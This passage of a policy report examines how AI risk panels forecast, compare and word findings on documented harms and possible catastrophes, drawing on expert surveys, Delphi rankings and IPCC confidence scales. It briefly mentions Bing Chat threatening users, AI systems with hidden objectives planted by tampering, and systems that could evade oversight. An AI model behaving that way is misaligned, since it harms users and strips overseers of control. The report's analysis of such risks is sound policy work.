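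Another reader raised a problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve, which is that AI risk has no natural baseline. For an asteroid, forecasters can estimate the risk if people do nothing and then subtract the effect of deflecting it. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a product that people will buy, so two forecasters who both say 3% may be assuming very different amounts of safety work.

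### What the track records support

Several forecasts about AI can now be compared with what happened.

| Forecast | Median or group estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (2022 tournament) | AI experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 |
| AI matches top virologists on a troubleshooting test | After 2030, according to most participants | April 2025 |
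| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Beginners with AI who complete three laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% |

The first three forecasts were about test scores, and in each, progress either outpaced the forecast or had nearly done so with more than seven months left. The fourth was about people using AI for practical work, and forecasters expected too much. One trial is thin evidence that forecasters overestimate practical effects, but the result fits the gap between benchmarks and real work at OpenAI and Google. If a panel predicted faster progress in every forecast because experts had underestimated AI, it would probably improve its predictions of test scores and worsen those of practical effects.

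The records also don't show that one type of forecaster is always better. Superforecasters did worse than AI experts on the Olympiad. They came closest on the laboratory trial, predicting 16% for beginners with AI, while virologists predicted 40%, but the samples were too small to be sure of the ranking. A panel is better off reporting superforecasters' and experts' forecasts separately than averaging them.

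This evidence does not show whether 3% or 0.38% is closer to the true risk of extinction. Even on outbreaks, where forecasters had a related trial to learn from, the most accurate forecasters' estimates differed little from the group's. The 15 people who best predicted the trial and related questions initially gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group.

Narayanan and Kapoor instead favour forecasts of milestones, such as benchmark results or effects on jobs, because people can check them within a few years. But the milestone has to be worth predicting. They cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040, which it defined as doing well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. More than 1,300 forecasters had collectively put the probability at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor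 agreed with that forecast but thought it meant very little for policy.

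## Comparing documented harms with possible catastrophes

According to Bengio and colleagues, governments commissioned the Safety Report because a clear understanding of AI risks would let institutions respond in proportion to how severe and likely those risks are. That requires comparing risks, but the 2026 edition groups the eight it covers by cause and doesn't rank them. Its order, with AI-generated content first and loss of control sixth, doesn't indicate which is worse. A finance ministry still has to divide its budget between helping fraud victims and preparing for an epidemic, and any division implies a judgement about which matters more.

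### Why a single ranking is hard

The harms have no common unit. Fraud costs people money, sexual deepfakes humiliate them, and epidemics kill them. To rank all three on one scale, somebody has to decide how much money or humiliation is as bad as one death, and data cannot settle that.

The quality of the evidence also differs. A survey of victims and a forecast by a few dozen experts can both produce a percentage, but better data might change the survey figure by half and the forecast by a factor of ten. A ranking that includes only the central estimates does not show this difference in uncertainty.

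The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that many present harms fall disproportionately on already disadvantaged populations, whereas an engineered epidemic could kill people anywhere, including those who have never used AI. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the debate about utopia and doom nor a focus on immediate harms captures what AI may do in the global South. It cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predated large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots.

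Harms differ in whether they can be undone. A bank can refund a fraud victim, but nobody can recall an image that thousands of people have saved, and humanity could not recover from extinction. A present harm can be permanent, as a suicide is, and a future one, such as a wave of unemployment, might pass in a few years.

### Multiplying probability by deaths

The usual way to compare a certain harm with an uncertain one is to multiply the probability by the size of the loss. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert's estimate of the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on a test. The rise is 1.2 percentage points:

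0.012 × 100,000 = 1,200 expected deaths a year

The probability could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The death toll is a minimum, since 100,000 was the survey's threshold.

| Rise in annual probability | Expected deaths if the epidemic kills 100,000 | Expected deaths if it kills 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 points | 120 | 12,000 |
| 1.2 points | 1,200 | 120,000 |
| 12 points | 12,000 | 1,200,000 |

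The true rise could also be close to zero, since a later group of forecasters still gave a median of 0.3% after AI had passed the test.

The figure of 1,200 deaths a year is an average. In most years nobody would die, but in a very bad year at least 100,000 people would. The calculation treats this risk as no worse than losing 1,200 people every year, although hospitals could cope with 1,200 deaths a year and might collapse in a very bad one. It also leaves out illness among survivors, economic damage and who dies.

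To compare the result with a documented harm, suppose that 500,000 people a year become victims of sexual deepfakes. This number is invented. The epidemic risk then ranks higher for anyone who thinks one death is worse than about 417 such cases. If the epidemic's probability could be ten times higher or lower, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 42 to 4,167 cases, so someone who considers one death as bad as 1,000 cases can't tell from these figures whether the epidemic risk or the deepfake harm should come first.

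### Present harms that build up

Multiplying each risk separately also assumes that the harms don't affect one another, which Kasirzadeh (2024) questions in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Most writing on these risks describes a "decisive" catastrophe, in which an extremely capable system causes a sudden disaster. Kasirzadeh, who later helped write the 2026 Safety Report, adds an "accumulative" kind, in which smaller harms weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock.

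To illustrate how AI harms could combine into a catastrophe, Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040. Manipulation has made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier harms would have ended civilisation alone, but together they left it unable to withstand the attack.

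*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already suggested that existing AI could increase existential risks from other sources. Kasirzadeh goes further by describing how the damage would spread. A disturbance would start in one part of society, travel to others that depend on it, grow through feedback and pass a threshold beyond which society couldn't return to normal.

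One objection is that a collapse of this kind would not be an existential catastrophe, because past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. But the world recovered from COVID-19, and the same connections also allow help to spread. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and a reason to build better monitoring, and leaves the level of the critical thresholds to later research. Until someone can estimate those thresholds, governments can't use the theory to judge how close they are to one.

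Reducing a present harm may also make a catastrophe less likely, which matters when panels rank risks. Suppose an anti-fraud programme prevents $1 billion of losses and also lowers the chance of a $10 trillion collapse by 0.01 percentage points. The lower risk is worth another $1 billion in expectation, which doubles the programme's value. These figures are invented, and the real reduction in risk could just as well be zero. Supporters of almost any programme could claim that it has a small effect on a huge catastrophe, so a panel should probably mention such benefits without adding them to the total.

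### The UN advisory body's poll in 2024

Several exercises have asked experts to judge both kinds of harm on one scale. The UN advisory body that proposed the UN Panel commissioned one, which ran from 13 to 25 May 2024. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* reports its results, based on answers from 348 experts in 68 countries. For each of 14 areas, the experts rated how concerned they were that existing or new harms from AI would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread in the next 18 months".

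| Area | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity | 78% |
| Use in armed conflict by states | 75% |
| Inequality from control over AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% |
| Discrimination | 67% |
| Environmental harm | 55% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, including loss of control | 42% |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% |

Only the last two areas worried fewer than half the experts. But the poll asked how much harm would grow over a year and a half, so a harm that was already enormous and likely to stay the same should have scored low, as should a catastrophe that an expert expected in 2035. Concern also combines likelihood with severity, so two experts could give the same answer, one because a harm seemed likely and the other because it would be severe. The organisers first invited experts from the networks of the advisory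 body and the UN technology envoy's office, then added others to improve the balance.

The poll is now mainly of historical interest because experts answered it before AI agents were widely used. Even then, one in six of the experts most worried about unintended harms said agents could have some of the most surprising or significant effects on risk by 2025.

### A newer ranking of 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a longer horizon and asked for probabilities. They ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in 37 countries between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts finished it. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue unintended goals.

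For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), over the five years to September 2030. A harm was catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. Experts did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts. Specifying these assumptions was sensible, since researchers often disagree about future risks because they expect society to respond differently, as Bengio noted in the 2024 interim report.

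| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

These five risks have the highest mean severity, but their scores are so close that their order means little. The margins of error for the first four probabilities also overlap.

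Averaging the levels creates a larger problem because it makes catastrophic risks look much closer to ordinary ones than they are. For deaths and injuries, the study defined level 3 as 1 to 99 casualties, level 4 as up to a million deaths and level 5 as more than a million. A risk that is certain to cause level 3 harm and a risk with equal chances of level 1 and level 5 both have a mean severity of 3, but the first harms at most 99 people and the second kills more than 500,000 on average.

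The financial threshold may have had the opposite effect. If $100 billion in losses and a million deaths are equally catastrophic, each death counts for only $100,000, whereas US regulators usually value preventing one at more than $10 million. A risk that mainly causes financial losses can therefore reach the top level quite easily. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some risks already caused more damage than that in a year. They warn that small changes to such thresholds could move individual risks above or below 10%.

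Experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if no new safeguards were added. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues caution against this reading because they didn't ask for a combined probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. Some categories also overlap. An AI system that helps design a biological weapon could fall under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

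The experts may also be more worried than most of their colleagues. Some nominated themselves, and only 20% of the 826 people with trackable invitations completed the survey. The study's many authors include at least six writers of the 2026 Safety Report, such as Stephen Casper and Malcolm Murray, as well as UN Panel member Aleksandra Korolova. Most of these authors contributed as experts, so if a future report from either panel cites this ranking, it will partly be citing its own contributors' opinions.

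### How horizon and wording change the order

Experts in the UN poll ranked AI systems acting dangerously on their own near the bottom, while those in the Delphi study ranked dangerous capabilities first. The longer time horizon probably explains part of the difference, but the two studies also asked different experts different questions at different times, and dangerous capabilities include those that people misuse.

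A hypothetical example shows how the time horizon alone can affect the comparison. In it, fraud costs $2 billion every year. A catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and its probability is 0.05% in the first year and doubles each year after that.

| Horizon | Fraud | Expected loss from catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| 5 years | $10 billion | $15.5 billion |

The facts are the same in both rows, but the order is reversed. A minister with an election in 18 months and a civil servant planning for 2031 could agree on every probability and still disagree about priorities.

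Saeri and colleagues' results show how much a risk's ranking depends on the question asked. They also asked all the experts to choose the three risks that worried them most. Overreliance on AI came eighth on that list but 20th by severity. Some of the difference may be because only people with relevant expertise rated each risk's severity. The severity scale may also have missed something that experts care about.

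The definition of a catastrophe matters even more. An earlier forecasting tournament set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, and its estimates of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The Delphi study's highest figure, 21.5%, is about 60 times the top of that range. Quoted expert probabilities of "catastrophe" should include the threshold and the deadline.

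### When to act and when to wait

A government doesn't have to rank risks to decide whether a particular safeguard is worth its cost. Suppose a harm would cost *L* and has a probability *p*. A safeguard costs *C* and would prevent part of the loss, *A*. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the government pays *C* and still expects to lose *p*(*L* − *A*). Acting is cheaper when

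*C* + *p*(*L* − *A*) < *pL*, which simplifies to *pA* > *C*

The government should act when the probability of a disaster multiplied by the avoidable loss exceeds the cost of acting. Say a disaster would cost $100 billion, and a $200 million programme would prevent half of that loss. The programme is worthwhile if the probability is above 0.4%, which is $200 million divided by $50 billion. It would save an expected $500 million at a probability of 1%, but only $50 million at 0.1%, which is less than it costs.

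The government therefore only needs to judge whether the probability exceeds 0.4%. Experts can disagree even about that. The middle half of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters put the probability of a large outbreak in 2028 between 0.005% and 1%, so some would buy this programme and others would reject it.

The formula counts only the loss that a measure could avoid, so a safeguard that wouldn't work is a waste of money however severe the danger. The same formula applies to documented harms, for which the probability is 1 and the uncertainty is about how much of the damage a measure would prevent.

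Besides acting now or never acting, a government can wait for better evidence. In this hypothetical case, there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and if it is, it will cost $50 billion unless the government brings in a rule that costs $2 billion over its lifetime. A year of research would settle whether the danger is real. If it is, there is a 20% chance that the disaster happens during that year, before a waiting government can act.

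| Choice | Gain if the danger is real (10%) | Gain if it isn't (90%) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule now | $48 billion | −$2 billion | $3 billion |
| Wait a year, then decide | $38.4 billion | 0 | $3.84 billion |
| Temporary rule now, review after a year | $48 billion | −$0.2 billion | $4.62 billion |

Waiting is better than the permanent rule because it usually saves the government from paying for something useless. But the permanent rule is better if the chance of the disaster striking in the first year is above 37.5%. Waiting is also a mistake if the government learns nothing from the research. If it then adopted the rule anyway, its expected gain would fall to about $2 billion.

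The temporary rule does best because it gives protection during the year and costs only $200 million if the danger turns out to be imaginary. This depends on the government being able to repeal it, because if the rule becomes entrenched, it costs as much as a permanent one.

Irreversibility can therefore be a reason to act early, because a permanent catastrophe would leave no second chance to learn from it, but there is more reason to wait if the policy itself would be permanent.

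Multiplying a harm's probability by its size becomes unreliable when the possible loss is almost unlimited. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-thousand chance amounts to eight million. Nobody can say which of those two probabilities better fits extinction by AI. Someone who also counts all future generations could use nearly any probability of extinction to justify almost any sacrifice to prevent it.

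### How much evidence should policy need?

Many people think governments should have strong evidence before they regulate AI, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives several examples of this view. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, he said policy had to rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new rules until people understood AI's "marginal" risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems.

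The same demand for evidence can delay action on present harms. Jacob Helberg, then a senior adviser at a Stanford University centre, said there hadn't been "massive evidence" of AI discrimination. So the dispute about evidence isn't only between people concerned about present harms and those concerned about future risks.

Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of proof favours harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger had made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, and engineers discounted warnings partly because of that record. Companies also choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and the company never published a report explaining why. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research.

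The comparison with tobacco has limits. The tobacco industry asked for more evidence when a good deal already existed, some of it in the industry's own files. Much of the missing evidence on loss of control may not exist anywhere yet. A call for more evidence can also be correct even if dishonest people have made the same argument before.

Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish two types of rule. Substantive rules, such as a ban on releasing a certain model, limit what developers may do with their systems. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, report incidents or let outsiders assess risks. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence.

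They listed 15 measures of this kind and checked seven jurisdictions for them in February 2025. The EU had at least partly adopted 14. The UK had only one, a government institute that studies AI risks. Courts could not compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors in any of the seven.

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They proposed first listing the risks, researching the marginal risk of each, listing possible policies and planning which policies would suit which circumstances. Casper and colleagues call these milestones too vague, since existing reports arguably meet some of them already. They also object that the article didn't disclose five authors' industry ties.

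The two groups agree more on the main question than their papers' titles suggest. Both would demand good evidence before a burdensome restriction. Bommasani's group also supported incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues say it gave regulators no specific role in either. Bommasani and Casper both later helped write the 2026 Safety Report.

There are still good reasons to worry about premature rules. A rule that applies above a certain amount of computing power may soon cover the wrong models, and Casper and colleagues concede that computing power can be a poor guide to risk. They say the cost of registration is practically negligible, which is probably true for a large company. Independent risk assessments cost more, and that cost would burden small developers most. Critics also fear that each process rule will lead to a stricter one. Casper and colleagues reply that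 this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers.

Under the formula, process rules impose little burden but also prevent little harm by themselves. Their value comes from improving later decisions, which requires officials who can understand what companies submit. Most governments lack such staff and should probably hire them before requiring companies to submit documents.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

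A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears about threats to human existence must not distract policymakers. If the editorial and the committee are right, a panel that covers documented harms and possible catastrophes in one report could weaken the response to the documented harms.

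Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives reduce concern about immediate harms in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how likely various outcomes were, how much they would matter or whether AI could cause them.

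People who read about existential threats became more convinced that AI could cause them, but they did not consistently become less concerned about immediate harms. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, headlines about existential threats lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of hypotheses. The third experiment, which was larger, found a rise of 0.11 points. Based on the published figures, the plausible range for that change is from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely.

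This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make the public care less about present harms. But the people who complain about distraction are mostly concerned about governments, funders and newspapers. Members of the public can worry about two things at once, but a ministry that hires ten specialists in biological weapons can't spend the same money on investigating fraud. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments don't show how such narratives affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

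*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked at public and policy debate and found the claim that discussing existential risk distracts from immediate harms largely unsupported. Attention to immediate harms had not fallen, and in some cases it had grown alongside discussion of existential risk. This weakens the claim, but attention to immediate harms might have grown faster without that discussion.

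Space in the Safety Report is limited, and the 2026 edition's focus on frontier AI pushed out some documented harms, such as bias, but not others, such as sexual deepfakes and fraud. This is one small example, but it suggests that attention to possible catastrophes can distract institutions from present harms where money, staff or pages are fixed. It is better to check budgets and tables of contents for this effect than to assume it.

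### Alternatives to a single ranking

The simplest alternative to a single scale is to keep separate lists. A panel could rank documented harms by the number of victims and the damage to each, rank prospective risks by probability and possible size, and note the quality of the evidence for each entry. It would then not have to compare survey results with guesses about the future. A government would still have to make that comparison when dividing its money between the lists, but elected politicians would be making the choice openly, instead of experts making it through the design of a scale.

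Governments can also set a tolerability threshold for each type of harm, a level they refuse to accept regardless of other risks. Aviation and nuclear power work roughly this way. Thresholds remove the need to measure different harms in a common unit, because a government can compare deaths with a limit on deaths and privacy breaches with a limit on breaches. Saeri and colleagues say that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. By that standard, 18 of their 24 risks would need urgent action, so the threshold wouldn't help a ministry that can afford only three programmes decide which risks to address. Thresholds also require reasonably reliable probabilities, which aren't available for the most speculative risks.

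Ranking measures is often more practical than ranking risks. Experts in the Delphi study estimated that pragmatic safeguards would cut the chance of catastrophe from competition between developers or states by about 10 percentage points, to 7%, while the chance from environmental harm would still be 12% with safeguards. A government might reasonably spend its next million on reducing the competition risk, even though the environmental risk would remain larger. But Saeri and colleagues didn't ask what the safeguards would cost or which ones would work, so their figures aren't enough to rank measures.

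Some measures help against both documented harms and possible catastrophes, so comparing the two matters less. Better software security protects hospitals from today's ransomware and would make it harder for a future AI system to take over computers. Incident reporting helps regulators count present victims and may reveal early signs of something worse. Kasirzadeh proposes a similar combination, in which regulators in each sector watch for harms that build up and a central body oversees the most advanced systems. If the documented harm alone justifies a measure, a government can adopt it without settling how likely a catastrophe is.

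Such measures can't address every harm. Screening orders for synthetic DNA can help prevent an epidemic, but a teenager whose classmates have made a deepfake of her needs the deepfake removed.

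## Wording the findings, recording disagreement and keeping them current

After weighing the evidence on a risk, a panel has to word its findings for readers who differ a good deal in what they understand by "likely" or "plausible". A finding that was accurate when written may also be out of date by the time a minister quotes it.

### The climate panel's two scales

The IPCC, the climate panel on which the Safety Report was modelled, has written rules for wording its findings. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) ask authors to express their certainty about a key finding as either confidence or likelihood. Confidence is a judgement, in words, of how well founded the finding is. Likelihood is a probability, expressed in permitted terms that each stand for a stated range.

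Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then use both ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Better evidence and wider agreement should raise confidence, but no formula sets the level, so two teams could reasonably choose different levels from the same ratings. Each chapter must also contain a "traceable account" of the evidence and how the authors judged it.

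| Likelihood term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence differs from probability, since a person can have very high confidence that a fair die is unlikely to land on six. The likelihood ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", and authors should choose the most informative wording. They must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

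Authors can use a likelihood term if they can estimate a probability and have high confidence in the estimate. If they know only the direction of an effect, they assign a level of confidence where possible. For a finding with limited evidence and low agreement, they report only the ratings for evidence and agreement.

### How the AI panels use "likely", "plausible" and "rule out"

Neither AI panel appears to define scales like these. The UN Panel's report contains none, and the introduction to the 2026 Safety Report, where a reader would look for one, explains the report's scope and evidence but not the wording of its findings.

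Bengio and colleagues use "likely" for several kinds of claim. They predict, without giving a date, that AI will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks. They say adoption rates across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America likely remain below 10%, a present-day statistic that could be measured. They also make the technical judgement that synthetic DNA is likely the most straightforward way to create modified pathogens. On the IPCC's scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, but readers can't tell whether Bengio and colleagues had any such figure in mind.

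Their table of cyberattacks shows how the meaning of these terms can shift. It says AI "very likely" contributed to the rise in phishing but only "likely" contributed to influence operations. The only difference in the reasons given is an extra one for phishing, which is that it is clearly within AI's capabilities. "Very" therefore seems to mark an extra reason, which is closer to a level of confidence than to a probability of 90%.

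"Plausible" is even vaguer. Bengio and colleagues call it plausible that AI progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate by 2030, which excludes almost nothing. In the section on loss of control, they report that some experts find human extinction plausible and others find it implausible. Two people who both put the chance at 2% could disagree about whether that counts as plausible.

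The Safety Report's opening pages give three versions of the same finding about biological weapons. In the list of key developments, developers could not rule out that their models might "meaningfully help" novices. In the executive summary, they could not exclude that the models might "assist" them. In the introduction, they could not "confidently" rule out assistance. These differences change how much "could not rule out" means. Even an ordinary search engine assists a novice a little, so no test could exclude all assistance, though a good one might exclude meaningful help.

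A similar mismatch appears in the report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In the executive summary, the Panel credits AI agents in automated chemistry laboratories with speeding up materials discovery more than tenfold. In the main text, it reports more than tenfold higher data throughput. The claim in the summary is larger, though the evidence is the same, because a laboratory that collects data ten times as fast will not necessarily find useful materials ten times as fast.

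### What the "evidence gaps" passages add

Each risk section of the 2026 Safety Report has a passage headed "Evidence gaps", which partly serves the same purpose as the IPCC's evidence rating. Unlike that rating, it often explains whether an estimate might be too high or too low. In the section on cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues warn that a test score can be too high if the model saw the test during training, and too low if the testers failed to draw out everything the model could do. They add that outsiders who gave some models better supporting software reportedly found greater abilities than pre-release tests had shown.

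The writers explain why the evidence on biological and chemical weapons is limited. They say they can't tell whether current tests overestimate or underestimate the risk, partly because most tests examine a single tool, while an attacker could combine several. Some developers also withhold results they consider too sensitive, and chemical risks have had less attention than biological ones.

But the passages don't include grades for individual findings, and they seldom show how far experts agree. Someone who reads only the executive summary won't see these passages.

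Without grades, readers also struggle to follow a question from one report to the next. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues identified a gap in the evidence on whether AI is equally capable of inducing true and false beliefs. In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI stated that false claims had proved as persuasive as true ones. New research may have closed the gap, or the UN Panel may have taken a firmer view of much the same research. If both panels had rated the evidence on a common scale, readers could tell which of these had happened.

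The UN Panel lists seven areas in which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". One is how individuals' use of AI leads to effects on society such as epistemic erosion, the gradual loss of a shared ability to tell truth from falsehood. The Panel calls this link poorly understood. That weakens its executive summary's claim that persuasive AI content is already eroding information integrity, so the list is worth reading before the summary.

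### Three findings in calibrated form

The rewritten findings below are an exercise for this reference report. Neither panel has graded its findings this way, and specialists might choose different grades.

| Finding | 2026 Safety Report, in short | Calibrated version |
|---|---|---|
| Documented: fraud and sexual deepfakes | Such harms are well documented, but data on how common and severe they are remain limited | People use AI-generated content for fraud and to make sexual images of others without consent. In a 2023 survey of ten countries, about 2% of adults reported the creation, sharing or threatened sharing of deepfake pornography of them, and the true share is of that order (*medium confidence*). |
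| Mixed: young workers' jobs | No effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations | In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations has fallen relative to that of other workers (*medium confidence*). It is unclear whether AI caused most of the fall (*limited evidence, low agreement*). |
| Prospective: loss of control | Expert opinion on its likelihood varies greatly, and current systems lack the capabilities | AI systems could come to operate outside anyone's control (*limited evidence, low agreement*). If a system could evade oversight, tended to do so and had access to critical infrastructure, regaining control could be extremely costly (*limited evidence, medium agreement*). |

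The opening sentence on fraud and deepfakes has no grade because Mastrandrea and colleagues let authors state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming. The 2% figure is given only medium confidence because it comes mainly from one survey and other definitions of abuse have produced much higher estimates.

For jobs, the grades treat the evidence of a fall separately from the evidence that AI caused it. The Safety Report's phrase "some signs" covers both, so a reader can't tell whether the writers doubt the fall itself or only AI's part in it.

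Loss of control gets no probability or level of confidence, as the IPCC's rules require when evidence is limited and agreement is low. The sentence beginning with "if" follows another IPCC rule by grading a cause and its effect separately. This helps with severe dangers because experts who disagree about whether such a system will ever exist may still agree on what would follow if it did. The "medium agreement" is a guess, because nobody seems to have asked a large group of experts that narrower question.

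### The case against scales when evidence is thin

Under the IPCC's rules, a panel would not give governments the numerical estimates they want for the most disputed AI risks. On loss of control, for example, it would report that the evidence is limited and that experts disagree, which Bengio and colleagues already say in plain English.

The likelihood terms are also too coarse at the bottom of the scale, where many catastrophic risks belong. The middle half of the Forecasting Research Institute's outbreak estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, and all of these would count as "exceptionally unlikely". Someone who expects a one in 20,000 chance and someone who expects one in 100 could both agree to that wording, although they would support very different budgets.

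Readers may misunderstand the terms even when a table defines them. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that people adjust the meaning of likelihood words according to how bad the outcome seems. Readers can also easily take "low confidence" to mean "probably false", when it means that the authors have little evidence. The guidance tells authors to present low-confidence findings only for areas of major concern and to explain why they include them, but such findings could make up half of a report on emerging AI risks.

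Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups grading confidence tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that their estimates stay too close to those in earlier versions. If one edition said "medium confidence", the next year's writers would need a reason to change it. Staying close to earlier estimates is a bigger problem for AI than for climate science, because the evidence on AI may have changed completely between editions. One remedy in the guidance is for each author to write down a judgement before the group discusses it.

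Even climate scientists have applied the system unevenly. In the IPCC's fourth assessment, one of the three working groups used only the ratings for evidence and agreement. In the fifth, author teams differed in how they related confidence to likelihood.

These are good arguments against putting a likelihood word on every AI finding, but they don't justify the present practice of leaving such words undefined. A writer who chooses "likely" is still making a judgement, and the lack of a definition makes it harder to check. The AI panels could start with the ratings for evidence and agreement, which need no probabilities and would have suited all three findings above. They could reserve likelihood terms for questions with a track record, such as next year's test scores. Where they have a probability range, they should print it instead of a word, as the IPCC guidance also advises.

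### How the panels record disagreement

A rating of "low agreement" shows that experts differ, but not what they differ about. In the 2025 Safety Report, contributors said they still disagreed on several questions, large and small, about AI's capabilities, its risks and how to reduce them. Bengio and colleagues are briefer in the 2026 edition, writing that contributors "differ on some points" but share a belief in open scientific discussion. They add in a disclaimer that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, of any writer or adviser, or of any government that supported it. As chair, Bengio therefore has ultimate responsibility for a document that may not express his own opinion. This is normal for a synthesis, but it means no named person has to defend any particular sentence.

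The 2026 edition is more informative about the disagreement over loss of control. It gives six references for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible and four for the view that they are implausible, so readers can look up who holds each view and why. It traces the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how they will be deployed.

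However, the number of references for each camp doesn't show how many experts are in it. The sceptical camp also combines two different arguments, that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities and that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Evidence can weaken one without affecting the other, and since February it has mainly weakened the argument about monitoring.

References do not always separate the sides of a disagreement. In a box on tampering (interfering with an AI system's development so that it later behaves as the attacker wants), Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers expect hidden objectives to become hard to detect, while others expect security measures to suffice. They cite one work in support of both positions. It may well discuss both, but a reader who looks it up to find the more optimistic researchers will also find those who disagree with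 them.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its report as "a broad consensus among its members" and doesn't expect any member to endorse every point. It calls their agreement broad "but not unilateral", probably meaning "unanimous". It doesn't say how many of the 40 members make a broad consensus, or name any finding that a member rejected.

The UN Panel does record some disagreements among researchers outside its membership, such as those over economic forecasts. Cautious estimates have AI adding less than 1% over ten years to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Other forecasts put gross domestic product 5% to 7% higher over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The Panel also cites a survey in which most of the disagreement remained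 even when the experts assumed the same rate of AI progress. They differed mainly over how labour markets would absorb AI, so better forecasts of its capabilities wouldn't resolve much of the disagreement.

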